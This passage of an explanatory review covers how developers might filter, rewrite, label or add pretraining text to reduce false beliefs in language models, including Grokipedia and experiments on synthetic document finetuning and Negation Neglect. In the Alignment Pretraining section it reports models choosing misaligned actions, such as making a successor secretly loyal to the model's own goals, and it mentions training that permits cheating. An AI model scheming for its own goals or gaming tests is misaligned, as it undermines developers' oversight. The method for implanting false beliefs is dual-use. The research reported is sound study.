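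Huang and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the two internal states and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32%. But it did only 1.6% better than random changes of the same kind, so much of the improvement may have come from disturbing the network at all. Correcting the judgment biases this way also lowered Qwen's scores by an average of 19 points across 25 tests of general ability, though Llama's fell by less than one point.

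### When an alleged bias is a reasonable answer

All these scores depend on the researchers knowing what an unbiased reasoner would answer. In *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a number of alleged biases in models are reasonable responses to the information they have. Thorstad calls this position cautious optimism, but is also willing to admit that other biases are real and to work on reducing them.

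Several examples from Knipper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. One describes an electrician and a therapist. One of them wears overalls and boots, the other wears dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which is the therapist. The approved answer is that it could be either, but clothes are evidence of a person's job. If half of therapists and a tenth of electricians dress formally for work, then even ignoring the overalls, the odds are five to one that the person in dress trousers is the therapist. A model that picks this person has made a sensible inference, although it should not claim to be certain. Asked a similar question about a photographer, Gemma 2-9B answered that there was no definitive link between clothes and profession, but that one man's style was more common in creative fields, and the researchers scored this answer as biased.

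Another example is a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the sure 100 counts as biased. But someone with only 60 coins could lose most of what they have. If the value of money to them grows with the logarithm of their wealth, a standard assumption in economics, they should take the sure 100. Their choice reflects how much they can afford to lose, and a model advising them should take that into account.

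The objection does not apply to some other items. A surgeon with an 11% death rate has a better record than one with an 83% success rate, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. If the two are otherwise equally qualified and treat similar patients, preferring the second is a mistake.

The same problem affects Kraishan's largest reversal. The bias score treats any shift between versions as an error because the two versions are supposed to contain the same relevant information. But Kraishan also suggests that a perfectly risk-neutral decision-maker would produce the observed loss-aversion score of −0.586. If that is right, a rational reasoner would not score zero on these questions, and a strongly negative score may not indicate bias. To interpret the score, researchers would first have to work out what an ideal reasoner with stated goals would score, then measure how far the model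 is from that.

To test for anchoring, researchers could vary where the prompt says the number came from. People seldom mention figures at random, so it can be reasonable for a model to move its estimate somewhat towards a number in the question. One version of the question could say that the number came from a lottery draw, and another that it came from a survey of similar companies. A good reasoner should ignore the lottery number and use the survey. A model whose estimates moved by 0.16 in both versions would be failing to distinguish a useless number from a useful one. A model whose estimates moved in neither version would be failing in the same way, but it would get a perfect score on a test containing only lottery numbers.

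## Filtering, rewriting and labelling the pretraining text

A developer who finds a false claim in the pretraining text can do three things about it. Filtering deletes the page. Rewriting replaces it with a version that another model has corrected. Labelling keeps the page and attaches a mark of its source or reliability. Each method has to work on an enormous amount of text. Grok 4.5 learned from more than 10 trillion tokens, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). (SpaceXAI is the new name of Musk's company xAI.)

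### Filtering

Developers already filter pretraining text, but mostly for reasons other than truth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and content unsuitable for the workplace. SpaceXAI mentions filtering for quality, safety and legality. Neither document lists false claims as a target, though filtering for quality might remove some of them.

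The filter for harmful text in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what a filter for false text would involve. The researchers had a GPT-4 model score sample pages for harm and trained a small classifier on 10,000 of them. To filter 600 billion tokens, they scored each page with both this classifier and Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model. They used the higher of the two scores because they preferred flagging some safe pages to missing harmful ones.

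False text is harder to detect than harmful text. Instructions for building a bomb look dangerous, but a page that gives the wrong dose of a drug looks just like one that gives the right dose. A refutation of homeopathy also uses many of the same words as an advertisement for it.

As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to read or write a token, and about 6*N* to train on one. Checking text by reading it with a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 14 billion operations per token, more than the 10 billion needed to train Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same token. For a model a hundred times larger than theirs, the check would add only about 1% to the computation used in training. Looking up each claim in outside sources would take far more computation.

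Even an accurate filter deletes a lot of sound text. Suppose that 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is false, and that a filter catches 90% of the false text but also deletes 2% of the rest. It removes 90 billion false tokens and 198 billion sound ones, so more than two-thirds of what it deletes is sound. Losing 2% of the sound text at random would do little harm, but a filter is most likely to wrongly delete pages that refute a false belief or record its history, which are especially useful.

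The experiment by Churina and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much filtering could help. When half of the new text about a fact was false, their models gave the false answer several times as often as when a tenth was false. A filter would have to delete about 89% of the false text to reduce its share from half to a tenth. However, these models had already learned the facts in pretraining, so the result may not hold for a corpus that a developer filters from the start.

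### Deleting bad text compared with adding good text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly compared filtering with adding good material, although their subject was the behaviour of AI systems. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

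For one model, the researchers deleted pages that matched a blocklist, about 9% of the corpus, and repeated other pages to make up the difference. This removed most discussion of AI, both favourable and unfavourable. For another, they kept everything and added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system chooses a good action over a tempting bad one. For a third, they added documents in which the AI system chooses the bad action.

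After identical fine-tuning, the models chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, such as making the successor secretly loyal to the model's goals. The researchers based the added documents on the main questions and wrote none for the held-out ones. The prompt for the fine-tuned models described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

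| Pretraining text | Main questions, before fine-tuning | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, with good examples added | 4.2% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked only slightly better than adding examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was trained on so little text about AI in high-stakes situations that it didn't learn what makes an action harmful. The added documents often described the temptation as well as the decision to resist it.

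Good examples also worked when they were added only at the very end of pretraining, with about a tenth as many tokens. The result on the main questions after fine-tuning was 9.4%. The average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45% when the examples were included throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only at the end. Filtering lowered it by one point. Each model was trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

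Tice and colleagues did not test factual beliefs, which might respond differently. Developers fine-tune a model to act as an AI assistant, and text about AI systems describes how such an assistant behaves, whereas text about homeopathy has no similar link to the model's role. The researchers also supplied about 2,800 good documents for each main question, and the held-out questions covered similar kinds of misconduct, so correcting false beliefs might take thousands of documents per myth. A blocklist can find text about AI but cannot separate false claims about vaccines from true ones. Documents may also add a new association more easily than they override an old one, as Jose and Stastny found.

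### What a model loses by never meeting a false belief

The main drawback of a successful filter is that it leaves the model without information about the myths it removes. People will still ask about astrology and vaccines. If the filter removes every mention of the claim that vaccines cause autism, it also removes the information that a fraudulent 1998 paper made the claim popular and that large studies later found no link. The model may then accept the claim when a user or a web page states it confidently.

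Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering left models with very little knowledge of particular technical topics. That is useful when the topic is dangerous, but a model needs information about a superstition to answer someone who believes it.

The last row of the table also suggests that some exposure to bad examples helps, because the model trained on them throughout pretraining did better after fine-tuning than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the rate after fine-tuning was 42 to 43%, so any benefit depends on timing.

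Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model raises a similar concern. It learns to tell true from false only because doing so improves its predictions. If every training example is correct, the distinction doesn't improve predictions, so training gives the model no reason to represent it. Real corpora are far messier, but the argument suggests that a model trained on a perfectly clean one would learn little about recognizing falsehoods.

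### Rewriting

Rewriting is meant to keep the information in a page while removing what is wrong with it. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B turn harmful pages into over 100 billion tokens of lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain the harm. They asked for each sentence to be safe when read alone. The same precaution makes sense for falsehoods, since models often learn a false claim despite a warning elsewhere in the document, as the next section explains. Rewriting, filtering, labels and examples of refusals together reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this result does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

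One of their published examples shows how rewriting can remove facts and introduce errors. The original is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. This opening omits the year and the city, and it adds the trees, which the caption does not mention and which are wrong, because the mob used a light pole.

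Some researchers forbid such changes. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) prompts a model to turn academic text into questions, but not to "add, infer, or correct information" from its own knowledge. This makes every detail traceable to the source but also preserves the source's errors. Developers who want a model to correct errors have to let it depart from the source, which also lets it introduce new errors.

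Suppose that a share *e* of the claims in a corpus is false. A rewriting model corrects a share *d* of these, but it also turns a share *c* of the true claims into false ones. Afterwards, the share of false claims is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)c

If 2% of claims are false and a rewriting model corrects 80% of them but makes 2% of the true ones false, about 2.4% of claims end up false (0.4% left uncorrected plus 1.96% newly introduced), which is worse than before. Rewriting reduces the share of false claims only if it corrupts fewer than about 1.6% of the true ones. A filter with the same error rate would discard some true claims but wouldn't add false ones.

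Rewriting also takes more compute. If a model reads a page, generates reasoning twice as long as the page, and writes a new version as long as the original, it processes four tokens for each original token. By the earlier rule of thumb, that takes 8*N* operations per original token, compared with 6*N* to train a model of the same size on the page.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to apply this method to the entire corpus of human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, he complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". That September, he said Grok would identify what was true, partly true, false or missing in a page and rewrite it accordingly. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as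 saying that this applied to books, PDFs and websites as well as Wikipedia.

The visible result is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Paoli (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* that many of them carry a notice saying they adapt Wikipedia's text. A review of 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, cited in *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that Grokipedia was highly derivative and put fluent narrative ahead of attribution. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's sourcing was often poor where the two encyclopedias differed.

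There is no public sign that the company has retrained Grok on a corrected version of human knowledge, the other half of the plan. Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" at its release in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But SpaceXAI's summary lists public internet data as the model's main source. The company also used text written by Grok 4.3 and other models, partly to cover subjects and formats where data are scarce. The summary mentions no rewritten corpus, but it is too general to rule one out.

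Grokipedia is still a useful trial of a model correcting a reference work. Adair, a journalist who founded PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. Grokipedia's version had 5,600 words and 32 errors, despite being labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Only seven of the errors were inventions. Another Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Two articles are a tiny sample, but they illustrate how a model can add errors to a page that had none.

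The system for correcting Grokipedia was also unreliable. By February 2026, Grok was both proposing and approving most edits, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson found no sign that any article had changed after 24 April (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including requests to mention that SpaceX had gone public. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

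Critics also object to the power that such a plan would give one company. In *‘Who controls the past,’ ran the Party slogan, ‘controls the future’*, Marcus compares the plan to the falsification of history in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but suspects it is harder to carry out than Musk thinks. Grok's history gives the critics some support. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The company said nobody had authorised the change.

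In the plan's defence, existing sources are not neutral either. Musk considers Wikipedia left-wing, and Paoli cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found "suggestive evidence" of political bias. Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones. That is a difference in tone, and an article with a negative tone can still be accurate. Adair grants that Grokipedia adds context and can balance articles that need it, such as the Wikipedia article about him, which contains no criticism of his work. According to Axios, many other companies are also exploring ways to adjust their models' answers.

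### How a rewriting model's errors would spread

A single rewriting model can make the same mistake on every page, whereas the many authors of an ordinary corpus often make different ones. Suppose 900 pages give a chemist's birthplace correctly and 100 give it wrongly. A model trained on them will usually answer correctly. But if the rewriting model has learned the wrong birthplace, it may change the 900 correct pages to match, and the next model will be trained on 1,000 pages with the same error. Training may partly discount scattered errors, but Krestnikov's experiments suggest that it does not discount consistent ones.

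Rewriting would also erase the disagreement that might have alerted someone to the mistake. If a model trained on the altered pages does the next round of corrections, it will probably keep the error. For example, a model trained on a corpus rewritten from Grokipedia would learn the false claim that Adair, a Pulitzer-winning journalist, once managed the Chicago White Sox.

Such errors can reach other companies' products. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

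A model's own judgment can still be useful. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on text that models had written and judged to be factual often reduced false statements more than fine-tuning on verified facts. A possible reason is that training on unfamiliar facts, even correct ones, can lead a model to make things up. But a model that holds a false belief cannot detect it using its own judgment alone. A safer procedure would keep the original pages and change a claim only when outside evidence and several separately trained models all indicate that it is false.

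Correcting isolated facts may also leave a misleading story in place. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that models trained on false posts about Australian bushfires stopped reproducing the posts' inflated number of arrests but still generated claims that people had been arrested for arson.

### Labelling

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of pretraining. The model learned to predict the text but not the domain. They left out the domains for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. This method takes almost no extra work, because most web corpora already record each document's web address.

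A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Keeping only the 70% of documents that a filter rated highest raised the score to 37.8%, and so did training on more text. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and each method had one training run, so these differences could be due to chance.

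The labels had a larger effect when the researchers put one in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt included the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% when it included that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. This fits Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a model can learn which of two random tags marks reliable statements. So a developer may not need to rate every source in advance.

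But labels can make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial grammars that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also warns that labels help only when the prompt is long enough. This matters because people often ask chatbots short questions or paste in text without its source. *The SMeL Test*, however, suggests labelled pretraining as a possible remedy for models' poor judgment of sources. To help resolve this, an experiment could test how well models trained with labels judge unlabelled pseudoscience.

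A label can also mark a passage directly. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, they steered it towards continuations after which it was unlikely to produce the marker. Developers could try the same with a marker for unreliable claims. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models steered this way were safest when the safety data was included from the start of pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues' good examples also worked when added late. Marking individual passages would be more precise than labelling text by web address, since a good newspaper's website may also carry horoscopes, but someone would have to decide which passages to mark.

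### Who decides what is false

That decision is fairly easy for settled falsehoods. PolitiFact reported that when Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts, the replies included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. People of any political view can check such claims against medical studies or public records.

Other disputes have no agreed answer to check against. Two governments may claim the same territory, and economists may disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. If a developer deleted one side, the model would learn to be more certain than the evidence justifies. Keeping both sides and making clear who holds each view is better. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia is partly about tone and the choice of sources, so correcting false statements could not resolve it.

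New evidence can overturn beliefs that seem settled. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A filter based on the textbooks of the time might have deleted the first papers that blamed a bacterium, and those papers turned out to be right. Filters should therefore target claims that have failed repeated tests and leave in new research that challenges the accepted view.

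People also need a way to challenge these decisions. DiResta and Robertson point out that Wikipedia's edits and the arguments about them are public. By contrast, after a mass rewrite in March 2026, Grokipedia's log began to list some accepted suggestions as rejected. Deletions from a private training corpus are even harder to challenge because outsiders cannot see them. Maini and colleagues propose publishing a "report card" with every dataset that gives the amount of each kind of harmful text. A similar card for false claims could list each claim the developer removed or changed, the evidence against it and the number of pages affected.

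## Adding documents that argue against false beliefs

A developer can also leave a false page in the corpus and add new documents that argue against it. The model then keeps information about the myth that a filter would have removed, and outsiders can check the added documents if the developer publishes them. The main technique is synthetic document finetuning. Researchers have mostly used it to make models believe false claims, as in the tests of belief depth, because a model is very unlikely to have learned such beliefs anywhere else. But a developer could also use it to teach true claims, including that a popular belief is false.

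### Synthetic document finetuning step by step

Slocum and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. To convince a model that market prices follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, they invented a researcher who discovered the pattern, an Oxford institute that confirmed it in 14 million trades, and brain scans that explained it. The description also settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Otherwise, documents could contradict one another.

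A language model then lists kinds of document (such as news articles and textbooks), proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. For a typical claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Next, the researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model sees the tag during training but isn't trained to predict it. Without these two steps, models tend to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One model that had learned false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. The tag helps because the model can learn to talk constantly about Relyvrio only when the tag is present, while still learning the claim itself.

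Finally, the researchers train the model to predict the mixed text, as in pretraining. To save computation, they adjust only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Jose and Stastny used the same method for their documents about cheating on tests, but with about 200 million tokens of synthetic text instead of 20 million.

### What makes the documents effective

To find out which features matter, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague about the claim, contradicted the description in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the set in several ways. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more clearly and directly each strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

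The reputation of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. Models learned the claim equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, particularly one that confronted the model with technical text. The result for reputation seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models favour claims in newspaper style. But the training data in that experiment contained two competing versions of each claim, whereas here every document agreed, so clues about which sources to trust were less useful. The result may also apply only to factual claims. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used synthetic documents to make a model more compassionate towards animals and found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective.

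Varying the documents helped mainly on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks. By analogy, a model trained on 40,000 rewordings of "homeopathy does not work" might answer questions about homeopathy correctly but still include a homeopathic remedy in a holiday packing list. Varied documents also worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length.

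Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the least plausible claims kept increasing with more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as generating new ones. For one very implausible claim, belief was 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000 documents, compared with 80% after training once on 40,000.

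The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted well whether training would succeed, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. If this also holds for true claims, rebuttals will work better on myths the model already half doubts than on those it firmly accepts.

### Negation Neglect

The obvious way to write a rebuttal, presenting the false claim with a warning that it is false, may still leave a model believing the claim. When Slocum and colleagues added warnings to their documents, the warnings weakened belief only in obviously false claims. Models easily recognised such a document as untrustworthy when asked about it, but training on it still changed what they believed.

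Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings on six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

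They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four types, including some meant to detect whether the model was only repeating the documents. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
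| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents with corrections | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four points. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. The researchers call this failure Negation Neglect. Belief stayed at a similar level when the researchers repeated the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They found the same effect in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

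Other labels failed too. In the smaller Qwen model, average belief rose from 12% to more than 97% even when the documents labeled the claim fictional or gave it only a 3% chance of being true. The 3% result is a problem for any plan to teach calibration by attaching probabilities to doubtful claims.

Corrections, which describe what really happened, worked better. For the Olympic claim, the correction named the real winner, Noah Lyles. Belief still averaged 39.9% and was highest for the more plausible claims.

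The best results came from new documents that denied the claim in the sentence that mentioned it, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% in the table is for the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank, probably because the documents repeatedly put his name next to the word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

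Some of the improvement may come from differences other than the position of the word "not". These documents described the claim as a myth throughout, while the documents with warnings described in detail a world in which it was true.

### Three rebuttals of astrology

Suppose a developer wants a model to reject the claim that people born under Leo are natural leaders. Here are short versions of three rebuttals, each with the closest result from the experiments.

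| Form | Text | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The following article is false. People born under Leo are natural leaders, because the Sun rules their sign. Do not believe this article. | 88.6% belief |
| Warning and correction | The following article is false. People born under Leo are natural leaders, because the Sun rules their sign. In fact, controlled studies have found no link between star signs and personality. | 39.9% belief |
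| Denial within the sentence | People born under Leo are no more likely than anyone else to be natural leaders. Controlled studies have found no link between star signs and personality. | 0% and 7% belief |

The first text would probably teach the model more astrology, because it is an ordinary horoscope with warnings added, and the experiments suggest that such warnings make little difference to what a model learns. The second would do better, but the model would still learn that Leos lead because the Sun rules their sign. Many fact-checking pages have roughly this form, with the full claim as a headline, the word "false" beneath it and an explanation further down.

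The third should work best, although it still puts "Leo" near "leaders". A model trained on thousands of such sentences might deny the connection when asked but still complete "Like most Leos, she was a born" with "leader". The developer could reduce this risk by also writing sentences that don't mention the stereotype, such as "A person's birthday reveals nothing about their character."

Denial within the sentence also depends on the model handling negation well. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models often fail to do so when answering questions. In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer to a question and its negation, for instance answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Failing to answer a negated question correctly is different from failing to learn from a negated sentence, but it is a reason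 to state the truth positively as well as deny the falsehood.

### New fabrications and old myths

Mayne and colleagues tested newly fabricated claims, which their models almost never believed before training, so the experiments measured whether documents with warnings create a new false belief, not whether rebuttals weaken an existing one. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict how rebuttals would affect a model's belief in astrology.

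A model has already learned about astrology from both believers and sceptics, and the sceptics' text may make a further denial easier to learn. But popular myths are usually more plausible than a singer winning an Olympic sprint, and corrections worked least well on the more plausible claims. Jose and Stastny's finding that documents add a new association more easily than they override an old one is another reason for caution.

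Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these pairs with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, and fine-tuned four small models on the mixture to reject or correct false claims. On average, the models rejected 76% of 200 new false claims, up from 46% before the training, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, rose from 40% to 53%. Their score on a test of general knowledge fell by only half a point.

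In another experiment, a model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of science claims and 62% of political ones. Raza and colleagues infer that the model learned patterns of misinformation that several subjects share. But it could equally have become more likely to reject any claim, and the test included no true claims to check for this. The main comparison was with the original models, not with models trained only on the ordinary questions and answers, so the corrections may not have caused all of the gain. Still, these models did not absorb the falsehoods, contrary to what Negation Neglect might lead one to expect, most likely because they learned to produce the correction and not the claim.

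### Why warnings fail

A model trained on documents with warnings could in principle learn that such documents exist and that their content is false. Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can reach this state but does not stay there with further training on the documents alone. They first trained a model on documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated warnings that the claim was false, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still rejecting the claim in conversation. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

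The model did not need the false belief to predict the documents well. Its average penalty on new documents of the same kind was 1.12 at the end of the first phase, the same as for a model trained without the questions. The researchers conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't know why. One possibility is that ordinary text contains few documents of this form, so models have never learned how to treat the warnings. In a small experiment, they tried to teach this with other examples, but the results were mixed or negative.

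The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes the problem more generally, as models failing to learn that something holds only under a certain condition. It compares the warnings to instructions that permit a model to cheat during training, which developers use in the hope that the model won't cheat in normal use. Such permission often helps a good deal, while warnings on documents mostly fail, and the post does not explain the difference. It suggests adding examples with neither the permission nor the cheating, so that the model can learn what the permission changes. The equivalent here would be documents about the Olympics with neither the warning nor the false result.

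Mayne and colleagues also ran a short unpublished test in which they described the claim in a user's message, which the model was not trained to predict, and trained the model to reply with the complete document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, possibly because it could take the claim from the message and did not need to store it in its weights.

The same explanation could account for a result from Slocum and colleagues. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not believe the description. They suggest that pretending kept what the model learned separate from its ordinary beliefs. But the instruction also contained the whole false description, so the model may have just relied on that text. Supplying the description without telling the model to pretend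 could distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether pretraining would go differently

Critics of the Negation Neglect experiments point out that they trained each model intensively on one claim. In pretraining, a document about Sheeran's gold medal would be one among billions, many of them accurate sports reports. A model that predicted Sheeran's name in every account of the race would do badly on those reports, so training would teach it to use the warning. Mayne and colleagues agree that spreading the documents through pretraining, or making smaller updates to the weights, could change the result. They found the effect with LoRA adapters of several sizes but did not test training that changes all of a model's weights.

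A related objection is that models know Harry Potter is fictional, although the novels never deny that he exists. If training always ignored the context that marks a text as fiction, models should believe in Hogwarts. Mayne and colleagues reply that many other documents discuss Harry Potter as a character in books and films. In an unpublished experiment, they trained models on an even mix of documents that supported a false claim and documents whose individual sentences denied it. The models' belief in the most outlandish claims ended near 0%, so clear denials elsewhere in the corpus can outweigh text that treats a claim as true.

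Models may also treat a story as fiction if it resembles existing fiction. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents in which a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often brought up the event in its reasoning and then dismissed it as something from a film such as *San Andreas*, although the documents contained no obvious mention of fiction. The researcher now suspects that the training was too weak, which could also explain why the model did not adopt the belief.

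A model's knowledge that Harry Potter is fictional is also less secure than the objection assumes. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a finished chat model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. The training raised the model's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real from 1% to 55%. The next section discusses this kind of damage.

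Their results nevertheless support one of the critics' points, that timing matters. When Nutter and colleagues added synthetic documents before the model's conversational training, the model learned to treat the invented names in those documents as real, but almost never made the same mistake with other made-up names. The belief survived later fine-tuning on 200,000 examples. But those documents contained no warnings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Negation Neglect would also be weaker at that stage.

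Retracted scientific papers come closest to a natural test. A journal usually leaves the text online and adds a retraction notice, much like the warnings in the experiments. In rough trials, Mayne and colleagues found models that repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This looks like Negation Neglect, but the models may also have learned the findings from copies published before the retraction.

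### Documents, answers and first-person reactions

A developer could also write rebuttals as questions and answers, the usual format for fine-tuning chatbots. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned false claims just as well from invented conversations as from documents when trained on both the user's messages and the replies. Belief was weaker when the models were trained only on the replies, as is standard.

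Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the two formats directly, although they were teaching a value, not a fact. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either roughly 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, all favourable to animals. On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on pairs scored 40.4%. This does not establish that documents are the better format, because the first model learned from 27 times as much text (5.12 million tokens, compared with 0.19 million). The documents were much longer, and training on the pairs covered only the answers.

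The advantage also faded. After training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference. The effect may not have lasted because Brazilek and Tidmarsh, unlike Nutter and colleagues, added these documents after the model's conversational training. Developers who add rebuttals late would need to retest the model after every later stage of training.

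Text can also convey a belief without stating it. According to a theory in cognitive behavioural therapy, a person's reactions to everyday events come from a few core beliefs about themselves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from this theory in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote roughly 340 short reactions to events such as a late bus from the point of view of someone who believed they were incapable. They did the same for five other beliefs, such as being worthless or lovable. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

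They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time. The models then chose among six replies to new situations, with each reply matching one belief. The questions covered topics that were not in the training data, such as how a person explains an event or copes with it. Models chose the reply that matched their training 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

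The belief also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Using self-doubting replies to teach a model modesty might therefore also make it respond "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

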